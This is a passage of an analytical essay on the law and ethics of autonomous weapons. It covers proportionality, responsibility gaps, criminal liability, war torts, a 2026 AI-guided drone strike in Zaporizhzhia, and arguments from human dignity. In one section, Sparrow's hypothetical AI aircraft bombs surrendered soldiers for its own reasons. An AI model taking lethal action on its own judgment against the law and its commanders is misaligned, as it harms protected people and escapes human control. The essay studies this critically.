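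He also argues that proportionality applies only once the weapon has chosen its target. This is less convincing. The rule forbids launching an attack that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, and people can have expectations about things they can't yet identify. An insurer expects a certain number of fires next year without knowing whose house will burn. Sari agrees that those who launch the weapon must still comply with the rule. He says they can send the weapon's data back to a person, have the machine judge proportionality itself, or program it to break off the attack whenever it detects civilians or civilian objects nearby. The first option slows the attack down, the second is beyond current systems in his view, and the third would rule out many useful attacks.

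### What the commander must know at launch

On either reading, the commander in the radar hunt needs to know what else could set off the munition. The ICRC says that activating a weapon without knowing this would be an indiscriminate attack, which the law prohibits outright. If there is a weather radar in the area, she has to know whether it matches the target profile. She should also know what the munition does if a signal disappears. According to its maker, the Harpy aborts its attack if the radar stops transmitting, but a different weapon might continue to the radar's last known position, even though the radar may have moved.

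She needs to know how far the blast reaches and who is likely to be within that distance of a plausible radar site during the two hours. An average for the whole area isn't enough, because radar crews choose where to park and may prefer the same hills, clearings and roadsides that villagers use. She also needs to know how much military advantage destroying one radar would bring, and for how long.

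Finally, she must know what other weapons she could use. The ICRC argues that choosing an autonomous weapon can't excuse her from a precaution that would have been feasible with a different one. If she also has a munition with a radio link that would do the job equally well, she may have to use that one.

### The school bus

Suppose she launches at 1:30 p.m., and at 3:00 p.m. a school bus with 30 children parks beside a working radar. The munition detects the radar's signal and dives. The radar is still a military objective, so the attack doesn't violate the rule of distinction. The question is whether the expected harm was excessive, which depends largely on whether anyone could have foreseen the bus.

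Suppose the bus keeps to a timetable and stands at that stop for ten minutes of the two-hour search. The munition will destroy one radar, which is equally likely to be at any of ten sites, one of them beside the stop. The strike is equally likely to come at any time during the search. The chance of hitting the radar by the stop while the bus is there is 1/10 × 10/120, or 1 in 120. If that strike would kill everyone on the bus, including the 30 children, the expected number of children killed is 30 × 1/120, or 0.25.

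The two readings treat this number differently. In its 2019 paper, the United States asked whether the risk of civilian casualties from activating the weapon is excessive compared with the expected advantage. Under that test, a commander might decide that an average of a quarter of a death is not excessive for an important radar. The ICRC asks whether each possible strike would be lawful. One foreseeable strike would kill 30 children to destroy one radar, and under the ICRC's reading the commander can't make it lawful by averaging it with 119 harmless strikes.

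The ICRC's test has to be limited to changes that are reasonably foreseeable, as the ICRC itself says. Otherwise it would forbid almost any attack, since a bus might conceivably turn up anywhere. A bus on a timetable is foreseeable. The American approach wouldn't let the commander ignore it either, because the United States accepts that she must take further feasible precautions even when the risk isn't excessive. She could end the search at 2:55 p.m. or move the boundary away from the stop, with little disadvantage. The readings would give different results only if no such precaution existed, for example if buses stopped at all ten sites at unpredictable times.

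Now suppose the bus has broken down on a road that no bus normally uses. The United States holds that decision-makers must be judged on the information they had at the time, and the ICRC's foreseeability test gives much the same result. The commander probably did nothing unlawful by launching, partly because the ICRC holds that the attack began at 1:30. That rule is designed to make her think harder before launch, but it also means that her decision is judged as of launch.

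The duty to cancel still applies at 3:00. She must call off the munition if an observer reports the bus, the munition has a link, and cancelling is feasible. Without a link she can't call it off, and if nobody is watching, nothing "becomes apparent". But an attacker's escaping this duty by using a weapon that detects less and can't be called back would be strange. Both sides avoid that result by looking at the earlier choice of weapon. The 2017 American paper says that, depending on the circumstances, it might be feasible to monitor a weapon and stop it if the situation changes. The ICRC goes further and says that designers must build in either the ability to monitor and deactivate a weapon or a reliable way for it to destroy or neutralize itself. The munition's two-hour timer might satisfy the second option, but at 3:00 it still has half an hour to run.

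The case is hardest when the enemy would jam any link. The commander could then argue that supervision wasn't feasible, and under the American reading she might launch lawfully if the remaining risk was low enough. Under the ICRC's reading, she would have to shrink the search until she could answer for every foreseeable strike, or use another weapon, and if she could do neither, she could not attack the radars.

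## Who is responsible when the weapon hits something nobody meant to hit?

Suppose the commander in the radar hunt does everything the law requires on either reading. She studies the area, ends the search before the school bus arrives and has a good reason to launch. The munition then dives into a mobile crane and kills the driver. The commander meant to destroy a radar, and the engineers meant to build something that finds radars. Anyone who locates human involvement in intention has to explain who is responsible for the driver's death, since nobody intended it.

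### The argument for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that in cases like this the answer may be nobody. A responsibility gap is a harm for which we can't fairly hold any human responsible, because a machine's behavior was neither intended nor foreseeable. The phrase comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, who was writing about learning machines in general. His argument runs roughly as follows:

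1. We can fairly hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose among alternatives in light of them.
2. Some machines go on learning while people use them, so their behavior depends on their surroundings as well as on their original program.
3. Neither the maker nor the operator can predict or control what such a machine will do in a particular case.
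4. So for some of the harm these machines cause, nobody is responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the system had changed its own settings since installation, so nobody could have predicted this wait. Matthias adds that a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so an error needn't mean that someone built it badly. He thought people would keep using such machines and would have to find a new way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

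The philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies a similar thought to weapons. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, run by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. Nothing malfunctions. The aircraft has reasons for what it does, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. He then argues:

1. People can fight a war justly only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
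2. The programmers aren't responsible for choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The officer who sent the aircraft isn't responsible if it really chose its own targets.
4. The machine isn't responsible, because we can't punish something that can't suffer.
5. So it is unethical to use such weapons.

The requirement that someone be responsible rests partly on respect for the dead, whose relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. Sparrow accepts that any war will include some accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame.

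The crane driver's death doesn't fit this argument well, because the munition dived at the crane by mistake, not for reasons of its own. Sparrow concedes that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that it sometimes unpredictably kills the wrong people, using it may be enough like firing long-range artillery that the officer who fires it is responsible. He worries about more sophisticated machines, which he compares to child soldiers because they can make their own decisions but can't bear responsibility for them. Matthias's premise about learning doesn't fit the munition either, if its program stays fixed in flight. The language-model agents that worry Davidovic, which remember past cases and interpret their orders, are closer to the machines both men had in mind.

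The comparison with child soldiers also seems to count against Sparrow. If a warlord arms a ten-year-old and sends him into a village, few of us would think the warlord less responsible for the killings because he couldn't control the boy. Sending someone he couldn't control is a large part of what he did wrong. Sparrow could answer that this makes the warlord guilty of sending the boy, but not necessarily of each death. The same distinction is a problem for the American position.

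### Responsible for the launch or for the death?

In its 2018 paper, the United States denied that there is any gap, writing that machines "are not intervening moral agents" and that people remain responsible for their decisions to use force, whatever weapon they use. The idea of an intervening agent comes up in law. If a woman lends her car to a friend and he decides to run someone over, we blame him rather than her because his free choice comes between her act and the death. No such choice comes between the commander's launch and the munition's dive, so the US view seems right for this weapon. But Sparrow thinks a sophisticated enough machine could break the link between the officer and the death without becoming responsible itself.

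The American wording makes people answerable for "their decisions to use force" and for their use of the system, but this does not fully settle who is responsible for the outcome. Suppose two commanders prepare equally carefully and launch identical munitions over similar areas. One munition hits a radar, and the other hits a crane and kills its driver. If commanders are responsible only for their decisions, these two are equally responsible, and if the decision was a good one, neither did anything wrong. The second commander could then take full responsibility for the launch, yet nobody would be to blame for the driver's death.

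A supporter of the American view can say that we treat ordinary accidents the same way. Matthias himself describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole during a sandstorm, when radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss. Gunners whose shell has a hidden defect are in a similar position.

This is a fair reply, but "responsible" can mean that someone deserves blame, owes an explanation or owes compensation, and someone can be responsible in one sense but not another. A commander who launched the weapon for good reasons may deserve no blame and still owe the victim's family an explanation. Her government may owe them money. Under the American reply, someone must explain what happened. The reply doesn't mention compensation, and whether the commander deserves blame depends on what she knew.

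Others besides the officer who launched the weapon may deserve some of the blame. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke answers Sparrow by arguing that we can determine who is responsible within the military chain of command. It is sensible to consider the testers, the planners and the general who approved the munition, since they all had a part in the attack. But if twenty people each did slightly less than they should have, a fair division of blame may leave each with a share far too small to match a death.

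### Four radars and forty trucks

To see what the commander's knowledge changes, suppose the enemy learns to keep its radars switched off, so she sends a version of the munition that recognizes radar trucks by their shape. The area contains 4 radar trucks and 40 similar-looking civilian vehicles, such as mobile cranes and drilling rigs. In tests, the sensor recognized 95% of radar trucks and mistook 5% of similar civilian vehicles for radar trucks. The commander launches enough munitions to attack every vehicle they identify as a radar truck. We assume that they examine each vehicle once and hit every vehicle they attack.

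She should expect them to identify 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 radar trucks correctly and 0.05 × 40 = 2 civilian vehicles wrongly. Of the 5.8 strikes she expects, 2 would be unintended:

2 / (3.8 + 2) ≈ 34%

So about a third of the strikes would hit something she didn't mean to hit, although she intended only lawful strikes and the sensor is "95% accurate" in both respects. This happens because there are ten times as many civilian vehicles as radars. The last column of the table below gives the chance that the munitions hit at least one civilian vehicle, which in the original case is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%.

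| Similar civilian vehicles | False-alarm rate | Radars hit | Civilian vehicles hit | Share of strikes unintended | Chance of at least one such strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5% | 3.8 | 2 | 34% | 87% |
| 40 | 1% | 3.8 | 0.4 | 10% | 33% |
| 4 | 5% | 3.8 | 0.2 | 5% | 19% |
| 400 | 5% | 3.8 | 20 | 84% | over 99.9% |

These figures assume that the errors are independent. If thirty of the vehicles were the same model of crane, the munitions might well attack all of them or none.

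Even if the commander knew all this, Matthias would say that it doesn't settle whether she is responsible. In a footnote he writes that knowing how 97% of elevators perform is no guarantee against errors and so is "not a useful answer to the responsibility question". He is right that she can't tell from the rates which crane the munition will hit. But people are often responsible for harm to victims they couldn't have identified in advance. Someone who drops bricks from a bridge onto a busy road is responsible for the windshield he breaks, even though he didn't know whose it would be. Sparrow's view is more plausible here. He says that if a manufacturer discloses that a weapon may attack the wrong targets, those who send it into battle anyway take on the responsibility.

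When the rates are known, the harm is foreseeable, so there is no responsibility gap in the strict sense. Whether the commander deserves blame is a separate question. When a munition identifies a truck as a radar, it has about a 66% chance of being right. That would satisfy Norway's standard for verifying a target, but probably not France and Spain's stricter one. The commander could have waited until the cranes left, or used a second sensor to reduce false alarms. If she did neither and had no pressing reason to hurry, it would be odd to excuse her because she didn't want to hit the cranes.

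The strikes on cranes count as unintended engagements, and the measures in the directive should make them rarer. But how many such strikes a commander may knowingly accept is a matter of judgment, which a test based only on fidelity to intention can't settle.

Now suppose she didn't know how often the strikes would be wrong. Who is responsible depends largely on why she didn't know, but in each of the following cases someone could have known better. She may have read "95% accurate" in the manual and thought that 95% of the strikes would be correct, an easy mistake that her training should have corrected. She may have known the error rates but not bothered to find out how many cranes were in the area. Or the maker may have hidden the false alarms from her, in which case most of the blame moves to the maker.

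Sometimes nobody could have foreseen the specific error. Suppose a construction firm brings in a new type of crane the night before an attack, and the weapon's sensor misidentifies it as a target every time. The commander still knew that she was sending the weapon among vehicles it had not been tested on, and she should have allowed for some error of unknown size. A weapon that learned in flight would be worse, since its false-alarm rate could rise from 5% to 30% after launch and make the test results useless. But anyone who released it knowing this could happen is responsible for that choice. That leaves a gap in responsibility only where people had no reason to expect even the *kind* of failure that occurred. Such cases probably exist, but they are fewer than Matthias's argument suggests.

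### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Criminal law is less flexible than moral judgment. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), a person is by default guilty only if she acted with intent and knowledge. She intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The statute's two most relevant war crimes here are intentionally directing attacks at civilians or civilian objects, and intentionally launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage.

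The commander didn't mean to hit any cranes, so a prosecutor would have to show that she was aware the weapon would hit one. ICC judges have interpreted the phrase "in the ordinary course of events" as requiring virtual certainty, notably in the 2014 appeal of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga. An 87% chance of hitting a crane probably isn't enough. With 400 civilian vehicles in the area, she would be virtually certain that the weapon would hit at least one.

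Likewise, if a general orders ten hunts like the original one, the chance that all ten spare every civilian vehicle is 0.95⁴⁰⁰, or roughly one in a billion. The general may therefore know that a civilian vehicle will be hit, though none of the ten commanders does. Even so, a defense lawyer could argue that foreseeing a strike on a crane isn't the same as *directing* an attack at it, and that the deaths of a few drivers are not clearly excessive compared with the value of destroying several important radars.

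Much of this difficulty would disappear if recklessness were enough for guilt. A reckless person consciously takes an unjustified risk, and many national legal systems punish reckless killing. In 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the sniping and shelling of Sarajevo. It held that a person attacks civilians "wilfully" if he does so recklessly, but not if he is only negligent. In 2009 an ICC pre-trial chamber decided, in the case against the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, that recklessness doesn't satisfy Article 30. Some lawyers still try to get around this ruling using the article's first words, "Unless otherwise provided", which allow a different standard for particular crimes. A commander who knew the rates and launched for no good reason might be guilty under the tribunal's approach but not the ICC's.

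The commander's ignorance also protects her. Under Article 32 of the statute, a mistake of fact is a defense if it means the accused lacked the required state of mind, and the article doesn't require the mistake to be reasonable. A commander who never asked about false alarms may therefore have a better defense than one who asked and launched anyway. Making recklessness sufficient for guilt wouldn't entirely solve this, because recklessness requires awareness of the risk. National military law can go further. American service members, for example, can face court-martial for neglecting their duties through simple negligence, but an army has to decide to prosecute its own officer.

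### Superiors and states

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, on the responsibility of commanders, contains a standard close to negligence. A military commander is guilty if forces under her effective control committed crimes because she failed to control them properly, if she knew or "should have known" about the crimes, and if she didn't take the reasonable steps in her power to prevent or punish them.

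A commander is liable under Article 28 only if someone under her command has committed a crime, and only people can commit crimes under the statute. If the munition hits a crane and the officer who launched it lacked criminal intent, there is no crime for her superior to have prevented. A commander therefore has a stricter duty to supervise her soldiers than her munitions. States could remove the difference by writing a similar duty for weapons. For example, a general who should have known that a munition was hitting cranes, and left it in service, would be guilty even if the officers launching it were not. Until then, Article 28 helps mainly when a report of the first burned cranes reaches the officers, they launch again with the knowledge the crime requires, and their superior lets them.

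Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when no individual is guilty. Additional Protocol I makes a state that violates the Protocol liable to pay compensation where the case demands it. Usually nobody has to prove a guilty mind, but there must be a violation. If the commander took every feasible precaution and the expected harm wasn't excessive, the strike on the crane broke no rule, and the state owes the driver's family nothing. It may still offer a payment without admitting fault, as American forces sometimes did in Iraq and Afghanistan.

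In a 2016 article on autonomous weapons, the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed a category of "war torts", serious violations of the law of war for which a state would have to pay even if no one had acted intentionally or recklessly. Her model is accident law. Industrial machines once injured many workers and bystanders without anyone committing a crime, and courts and legislators responded by making people pay for harm rather than punishing them. In many countries, for instance, a company that uses explosives has to pay for the damage they cause, however careful it was. In 2022 Crootof extended the idea to civilian harm from any weapon, including harm from lawful attacks.

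A rule like this would give the driver's family something that neither Article 30 nor the American reply gives them. It would also give the state a reason to reduce false alarms. If the state had to pay $1 million for each civilian vehicle hit, the original hunt would cost it an expected $2 million in damages, and a second sensor that cut false alarms to 1% would reduce this to $400,000. Nobody would have to prove what the commander knew, and the state would not save money by staying ignorant of the error rate.

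A rich state might treat the damages as a routine expense and pay them without accepting that the deaths were wrong. War torts could therefore only supplement criminal law, as Crootof intended. Under the 2016 version, a state would have to pay for the errors of autonomous weapons but not for those of ordinary artillery, so it might use artillery instead and kill more people. Some experts already argue that future weapons should be *required* to carry artificial intelligence, since a shell can't detect what it is about to hit. The 2022 version avoids this problem by covering every weapon, but it would cost states far more, and they have shown little interest in agreeing to it.

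### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On the evening of July 6, 2026, RBC-Ukraine's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* reported the regional governor's statement that a Russian drone had hit the grounds of a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. At that point, two people were dead and nine were wounded, including an eight-year-old boy. Seven weeks later, Kramer's *New York Times* investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, gave the final death toll as three. The dead were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old university student, and two men, aged 41 and 48 according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026).

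Ukrainian officials and drone experts told Kramer that operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station and left it to pick its exact target there, most likely propane tanks, but the drone hit a wall first.

The evidence that no human was guiding the drone that killed the three people is fairly good but indirect. The drones in its group, about six in all, had cameras but no antennas, and none was transmitting. Investigators found small, unencrypted Nvidia computers inside and said they held terrain images for navigation and code showing what kinds of target the drones had been trained to attack. Nvidia confirmed from the newspaper's photographs that the computers were its own. But those photographs show two other drones from the attacks on the city, and Meduza points out that the article doesn't show that drone's wreckage. Nearly all the other evidence comes from officials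 of a country at war with Russia.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that the operators chose a category rather than a victim, and uses this strike to argue that rules based on individual intent no longer work. International criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so he thinks a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if their weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching.

The sections of the Rome Statute above support his general worry, but the gas station is a poor example of it because the operators picked a specific place as well as a category. Local air defense officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming these drones at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks, along with military recruitment centers. A gas station can be a lawful target if, for example, army trucks refuel there, and Kramer says it is unclear why Russia chose these stations. If this one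 had no military use, sending a drone to blow up its tanks was an attack on a civilian object. That is a war crime if the people who ordered it knew what the station was, and a prosecutor wouldn't have to show that they had chosen Bubynets, or anyone else, as a victim.

If the station was a lawful target, the next question is how many deaths the operators should have expected. If the drone had missed the wall and done what they intended, it would have dived into a propane tank at a gas station in a city, with people close by. That could easily have killed more than three people. So the crash explains where the drone exploded, but it doesn't make the deaths unforeseeable.

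The drone's autonomy also makes little difference to whether intent can be a basis for blame. If the same people had programmed an older drone with the station's coordinates and it had hit the same wall, hardly anyone would say that intent no longer mattered. A Ukrainian drone expert called the weapon "a preprogrammed tool". That describes this case more accurately than a Ukrainian air defense commander's statement to Kramer that machines "are making decisions to strike", because people had already chosen the city, the station and the kind of object to hit.

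The main obstacles to a prosecution are the ordinary ones of identifying and arresting suspects. The ICC can try war crimes committed in Ukraine, and in 2024 it issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian officers and officials over missile strikes on the Ukrainian power grid, on charges that include directing attacks at civilian objects. None of the four is in custody. In the gas station strike, no published account identifies who chose the target or who launched the drone.

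Castellanos-Jankiewicz also wants the companies that build these weapons to be liable. That makes sense for whoever trained the software to recognize propane tanks, but less sense for Nvidia, which says the computer is a consumer product it doesn't sell in Russia. Resellers do offer it widely, however.

He also argues that when a drone flies without a link, nobody can check afterward what it saw or aimed at. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators recovered much of what the operators had instructed the drones to do, because Russia hadn't encrypted the computers and some of the drones failed to explode. A rule requiring such weapons to keep a protected record of their instructions would make recovery depend less on luck, but a state that expects the enemy to capture its drones has a reason to encrypt or erase that record.

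## If the weapon does what a person lawfully intended, can the killing still be wrong?

Suppose the commander replaces her radar munition with a drone that hunts people. It searches the same area for two hours and shoots anyone it detects in an enemy uniform. It finds a soldier alone at a stream, rinsing his socks, and kills him. He was an enemy combatant who hadn't surrendered, and no civilian was near. The commander had planned carefully and meant to kill any such soldier in the area. Nothing went wrong according to the intention account, but several critics would still call the killing wrong, even if the drone never made a mistake.

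### A decision about this person

One of these critics is the South African lawyer Christof Heyns, who in 2013, as a UN expert on extrajudicial executions, asked states to halt the development and use of autonomous weapons for the time being. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, asked both whether machines can target people properly and whether they should. His argument about the second question runs roughly as follows:

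1. Killing someone is arbitrary, and so violates the right to life, unless a human has considered whether force is really necessary in the particular case.
2. Whoever programs or activates a fully autonomous weapon decides in advance, about hypothetical situations, so nobody considers the particular case.
3. People whom the law of war allows others to kill still have a right to dignity, which means that others must take each of them seriously as a separate, irreplaceable individual.
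4. A weapon that kills people because of an algorithm's calculation treats them as objects.
5. So killing people with such a weapon violates their rights to life and dignity, even if it hits only lawful targets.

Heyns supports the second premise with a comparison to the mandatory death penalty. Many lawyers think a legislature violates the right to life if it makes judges impose death on everyone who meets certain criteria, because a judge must be free to consider the case and choose another punishment. He also cites a 2006 ruling by Germany's constitutional court against a law that let the defense minister order a hijacked airliner shot down. In both cases, legislators decided in advance that a certain category of people may die.

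The comparison with sentencing is limited because a judge weighs what the accused did, whereas the law of war lets soldiers attack enemy combatants for being combatants, however harmless they are at that moment. Someone who considered the man at the stream wouldn't need to find that he deserved to die. Heyns accepts that killing in war needn't be a last resort, and says that the law of war determines whether it is arbitrary. His first premise therefore relies on a claim he takes from Asaro, that this law implicitly requires a deliberate human decision to kill. Governments disagree about whether it does, as the dispute over Article 57 shows.

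It is also unclear how closely a human must consider each person. Heyns wants a human to deliberate about the particular case, but he says this can happen "somewhere in the decision-making loop" and needn't accompany every release of force. He suggests that a weapon that uses facial recognition to find one named person may not be fully autonomous, because a human chose that person. The commander might therefore meet his standard if she sends a drone after one general shortly before the attack. She probably wouldn't meet it if she sent the drone after anyone in uniform, even though she deliberated about the group.

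Having a person approve each target wouldn't necessarily satisfy Heyns either. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, cite a report of people authorizing as many as 80 machine-suggested targets in an hour, which leaves 45 seconds for each. If each target gets only that much thought, the dignity argument seems to count against these strikes too.

### Prudential judgment

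Human Rights Watch and IHRC argue that any decision to use force requires great care and respect for human life. They say humans can decide in this way because they have reason and prudential judgment, which is the ability to apply broad principles and past experience to particular situations. In their view, such judgment takes more than numerical analysis of data about lawful and unlawful attacks, so it would be "very difficult" for a fully autonomous weapon, however much data it could process. They also quote the Holy See's stronger statement that prudential judgment "cannot be put into algorithms".

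If prudential judgment is only "very difficult" for machines, the objection would no longer hold once a weapon handled new situations as well as a good officer does. The stronger claim, that machines "cannot" exercise such judgment, needs an explanation that the quotation doesn't give. The argument may be that no list of rules can cover every situation. Probably none can, but the language-model agents that Davidovic describes don't work only from lists of rules, and people can test how well the agents interpret an order.

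The uniform-seeking drone doesn't need prudential judgment to function, because it only compares images with a profile. The commander supplies the judgment before launch. The objection must then be that she judged too early, and that someone watching the stream might have noticed a reason to wait. Human Rights Watch and IHRC add that people tend to feel the weight of killing, and that empathy can restrain them, but only if they control whom to target and when to fire.

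### The freedom not to shoot

The law professors Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons obey the law as well as soldiers do, or better. They also doubt some of the usual talk about dignity. If people program a weapon to make only lawful attacks, they write, it isn't clear what separates their decision morally from that of a soldier at the front, who may be firing at coordinates from a distant headquarters. Their own argument is about choice:

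1. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them.
2. A person who can still intervene in an attack may spare a lawful target out of pity, on principle or on a whim.
3. If a weapon attacks without such a person, nobody can spare the target at the last moment.
4. It is part of human dignity, for attackers and targets alike, that nobody has fixed the outcome in advance.
5. So such weapons conflict with human dignity and with the humanitarian spirit of the law, even if every attack is lawful.

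Their main example comes from George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't fire, partly because a man holding up his trousers seemed to him a fellow creature rather than a "Fascist". The philosopher Michael Walzer, who collected several such stories, pointed out that the rules of war allowed soldiers to kill these men. Heyns tells a similar story about Franz Stigler, a German pilot who came upon a damaged American B-17 bomber in December 1943. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a medal, but he escorted it to safety.

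Shany and Shereshevsky's third premise is true of the drone at the stream, but it doesn't follow that autonomous weapons could use all the force the law allows against every lawful target, all the time, as they also warn. A commander can give a weapon narrower limits than the law does, for example by excluding soldiers who are alone or unarmed. But she can't list every reason for mercy that might come up, and probably nobody would have thought to program an exception based on a soldier's trousers.

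The fourth premise is harder to assess, because a soldier who is free to spare a lawful target is also free to shoot a prisoner. If this freedom is valuable in itself, a weapon that always obeys the law takes away something valuable in both cases, which is hard to believe about the prisoner. If only the freedom to show restraint matters, we have to ask how often people use it and what we would give up to preserve it. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that other considerations could override their argument, particularly if autonomous weapons greatly reduced suffering, and that it would be weaker if a weapon could imitate human restraint. They see few signs that states plan to build such a weapon.

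Their standard allows autonomous functions but requires a human who can intervene at some point while the weapon is engaging a target, so a supervisor with a stop button could meet it. But she could show mercy for Orwell's reason only if she had a picture of the man, because a screen that reads "enemy soldier, 96%" wouldn't show her that he was holding up his trousers.

### How real soldiers decide

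The law professor Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, makes the same complaint about most of these critics. He thinks they compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps fear and anger under control. He cites a large body of research on what people really do:

- American military cadets saw brief images of men holding guns or tools. They mistook tools for guns more often just after seeing a Middle Eastern man in traditional clothing.
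- Operators of the Patriot air-defense system received conflicting information about an aircraft. Their decision about whether to attack depended on the order in which the information arrived.
- High anxiety reduced the shooting accuracy of experienced infantry by 20 to 40%.
- Among severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets, 59% were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody could positively identify as combatants.

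Heller also cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. Compassion couldn't have prevented those deaths, because the soldiers believed they were shooting at fighters.

This is good evidence that soldiers often decide badly, but Heller also needs evidence that machines would do better. He cites one company's system that sorted images of consumer goods with 94.78% accuracy, and another's that recognized certain weapons with nearly 95% certainty. Schwarz and Renic object that these figures come from company material, the second from a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in places like shopping malls. Even if the figures are accurate, when civilians far outnumber fighters, many of the people such a sensor picks out will be civilians, as with the radar trucks.

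Schwarz and Renic also deny that critics idealize soldiers. They know of no critic whose argument depends on people in war being even mostly good. In their view, lawmakers designed the law of war for flawed humans who at least understand what it means to kill someone, and a machine doesn't understand this, however accurate it is.

Heller thinks people should certify a weapon and its targets before a battle rather than try to control the weapon during it. He calls this "meaningful human certification", a term he takes from M. L. Cummings, and gives the familiar reason that people usually think better before a battle than during it. His proposal is close to the intention account.

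But one of his own examples suggests that distance from the fighting isn't enough. In 2021 an American drone strike on a car in Afghanistan killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The general who investigated it blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. The military had expected a suicide attack from a car of that make and model at that location, and the drone's operators discounted signs that this was a different car. If the military had written the same expectation into a target profile, an autonomous weapon might well have hit the same car without stress or anger. *Crimes of Dispassion* also warns against assuming that unemotional killing is restrained, since colonial wars and genocides involved systematic violence.

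Heller discusses another of Walzer's stories, about mercy toward an enemy soldier. British soldiers at Anzio in 1944 spotted a German who was enjoying the spring weather, and decided to scare him away instead of killing him. Their sergeant thought they should have killed him, because his friends would now learn where the British trenches were. Heller adds that the German may have gone on to kill prisoners or civilians, and that an army whose soldiers often spared the enemy would lose.

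He also argues that such mercy is rare, since statistics from Vietnam suggest that about 90% of soldiers shot at the enemy in combat. But if the other 10% held their fire out of mercy, they may have spared many people. We can't tell whether they did, because soldiers may also fail to shoot out of fear or confusion, or because they never had a target.

Heyns and Shany and Shereshevsky would object even to a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, so the evidence about soldiers' mistakes doesn't refute them. It does show how much harm their view might allow. Heller quotes philosophers who imagine that autonomous weapons cut the civilian deaths in a war from 10,000 to 1,000. Shany and Shereshevsky could accept the weapons in that case. Heyns denies that saving more lives through better targeting outweighs dignity, because in his view the right to life protects a dignified life and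 not mere biological existence. That answer is difficult to accept, since the 9,000 civilians who would die without the weapons have dignity too.

### One wrong decision in Khowst

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a decision he made while leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. His platoon had been fighting in the Khowst mountains for twenty hours. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and getting closer, his snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, and they fired at the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

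Even so, Ramos argues that letting machines make lethal decisions in close ground combat would be a mistake. He thinks AI might have helped him by combining the sensor data and flagging contradictions. But he says software only computes probabilities, while soldiers have to work out what people intend. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He accepts that weapons without direct human authorization may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace.

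This case shows that a trained officer with good information can make a serious mistake, which supports Heller's view at least as much as Ramos's. A single case can't show how often officers make such mistakes, or whether a machine would have made fewer. Ramos says that every input he had pointed to the same conclusion, so a machine with only those inputs would quite possibly have fired too.

Ramos therefore bases his conclusion on his general argument about judgment and his experience of ground combat, not on what happened that day. His experience deserves some weight because he knows better than most people how confusing such a fight is. He also defends human judgment despite having an obvious motive to blame it, but this is stronger evidence that he is sincere than that he is right about machines.

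### Artillery, torpedoes and mines

Heller's main answer to the dignity argument is that, if it were right, far too many other attacks would also be wrong. A B-52 crew that drops bombs from 25,000 feet doesn't consider the people below one by one, and neither do gunners who return fire at a position that radar has located. The Mark 46 torpedo, which entered service in the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range after a helicopter drops it near a sonar contact. During the Cold War, the CAPTOR mine waited in deep water and fired a torpedo at any Soviet submarine it detected within range. Heller says that states have used such weapons for decades without much ethical objection.

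He also doubts that victims care whether a human or a machine chose them. Someone under fire from a distance usually can't tell the difference, and some people might prefer a machine, because it is worse to be killed by a person who could take pity on you and doesn't. But people can be wronged without noticing it, as when someone secretly reads their letters. So an attack could still fail to respect the victims' dignity even if they can't tell what chose them.

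Schwarz and Renic reply that the Mark 46 and CAPTOR aren't comparable to the weapons that worry critics most, which will use AI to identify targets from a much broader set of characteristics. They also discuss "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot at a suspected position to make the enemy reveal himself. The soldiers don't know whom they may hit, but they understand what it means to kill a person and can take responsibility for it. Heller can answer that the commander who launches a drone understands this too, which seems right.

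A better reply is that the drone, like the radar munition, may strike long after anyone decided to launch it. Heyns says respect for life means making the decision to kill as late as possible. This delay distinguishes the drone from artillery, but not from a mine, which can lie in place far longer before it explodes. Mines are therefore Heller's best comparison, but they are a poor example of a weapon that people accept, since most states have joined a 1997 treaty banning mines designed to be set off by a person. Critics can also accept the comparison and object to high-altitude bombing on the same grounds. That would be consistent, but their objection would then cover much of modern warfare, not specifically autonomous weapons.

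### People and objects

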